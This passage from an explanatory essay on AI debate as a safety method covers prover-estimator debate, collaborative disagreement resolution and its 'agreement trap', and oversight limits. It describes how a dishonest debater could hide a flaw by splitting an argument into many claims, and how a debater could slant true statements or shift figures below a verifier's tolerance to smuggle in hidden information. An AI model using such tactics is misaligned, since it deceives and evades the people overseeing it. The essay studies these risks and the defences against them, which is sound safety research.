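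For example, suppose the dishonest debater claims that a number of about 600 digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. A standard test quickly shows the opponent that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Finding it would be a large step towards factoring the number, and there is no publicly known way to do that quickly on an ordinary computer. If the judge can't follow the test and the opponent has to guess a range, the guess will be right one time in a thousand.

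A judge who understands division can follow every step here, so a complexity score would show no gap, but the debate would still go wrong 99.9% of the time. The number of steps would be a better warning sign than their difficulty, though many sound arguments are also long.

This didn't affect the 2018 theorem because the theorem places no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the error. The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) give the debater with the correct answer a larger expected payoff under the more realistic assumption that this debater has limited computing time. Those debaters argue about a computation whose instructions both sides have in advance, but a dishonest debater who can choose how to divide the argument, as in the factoring example, has more freedom to hide a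 flaw.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply called *prover-estimator debate*. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability instead of having to say which is false. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In a simplified version of the factoring example, the estimator knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false but not which one, so it gives each a probability of 0.999. Suppose the prover picks a claim and bets that the estimate is too low. If the claim is true, the prover gains 0.001, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.999. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can expect to gain

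0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

The prover can't gain from a flaw that neither side can locate. The estimator's small doubts about each claim add up. If it gave each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true, and the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge would have no reason to accept the conclusion.

The protection would also make it hard for an honest prover to win with this argument if the number really were prime, because an estimator who couldn't tell would be entitled to the same doubts. The guarantee therefore requires *stability*, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. An honest prover has to find a stable argument, and it is an open question how many true and important claims have one. Stability, like hierarchical complexity, depends on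 how the parts of an argument combine, but the two are different, because the factoring argument is very unstable even though its organisation is very simple.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A complexity score covers only the argument the system writes. The system may have reached its conclusion another way and written a simple justification afterwards. In that case, the judge could follow every sentence and still learn little about why the system made its recommendation.

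This can happen without deception. In the discussion of DeepMind's work, bhauth pointed out that a person's or neural network's sense that something is unlikely can be more accurate than any argument they can give for it. If debaters can use only what they can put into words, they will sometimes be weaker than the same system answering directly. Shah strongly agreed that this was a challenge. DeepMind's stated aim is supervision close to that of a human who completely understands all the reasons for a system's output, and a low complexity score for the written argument can't show that the judge knows those reasons.

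Irving and colleagues argue in partial defence that people may not want to rely on answers that no one can explain. An organisation could refuse to use such answers for important decisions and accept some loss of performance. It would still have to establish that the explanation and the decision were connected, for example by checking whether the system changes its recommendation when a fact in the explanation changes.

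### Giving the judge a different task

Two proposals from 2026 start from the judge's limits but don't try to measure them. The first is the collaborative method of Jiang and colleagues, which they call disagreement resolution. Two strong models that disagree look for the *crux*, the premise or step that divides them. In each of up to five turns, each model decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy approximately as

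accuracy ≈ P(agree on the right answer) + q × P(still disagree)

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the models still disagree. In the experiments this happened in at most 4% of cases. Raising q from 50%, which is guessing, to 100% would therefore add no more than 2 percentage points.

This makes the judge's level almost irrelevant, which is both the method's appeal and its main weakness. The formula assumes that the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, even when they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*. On the hardest set of questions, the two weak judges reached the right answer only 38.6% and 37.5% of the time when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the question together, compared with 58.0% and 56.8% when the models presented their cases separately. Claude alone had been right on 63.6%, so it must often have abandoned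 a correct answer during the discussion.

The models' stated confidence was little help in detecting this. Jiang and colleagues scored it by the squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting "high" confidence as 0.75. A model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. The models actually scored around 0.10 and 0.50, which suggests they were about as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers.

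With GPT-4o and Claude, the method beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest group of judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict in a debate. They also say that the method helps weak judges by reducing complex disagreements to simpler cruxes. Complexity scores could test the second explanation directly, by comparing the complexity of each crux with that of the arguments it came from. If the cruxes were no simpler, the gains would more likely come from deference.

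Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate. Holland and colleagues examine what can go wrong even when debaters make accurate statements and the judge reaches the right verdict. Many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them to serve another purpose. In a debate about the triage tool, one side could always pick cases in which a nurse made the mistake. The judge might correctly conclude that the tool saves lives, but also form an unfairly low opinion of nurses.

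Holland and colleagues study this mathematically using a debate about a long computation. One debater states the probability of each next step, and the other can challenge any figure. The verifier tests a challenged figure by sampling, and rejects it only if it is off by at least a set amount. That tolerance is 1/600 when the final result is about as sensitive to errors as a single step is. A debater can shift every figure by less than the tolerance with little risk of losing. Each figure then carries a little information about something outside the debate, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

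A complexity score would not reveal this, because the slanted and neutral transcripts could have the same structure. Holland and colleagues instead let the cross-examiner check for small errors that persist in one direction across rounds. This check narrows the range of biases a debater can introduce undetected, but it requires extra work from the verifier and doesn't guarantee that the transcript conveys nothing else.
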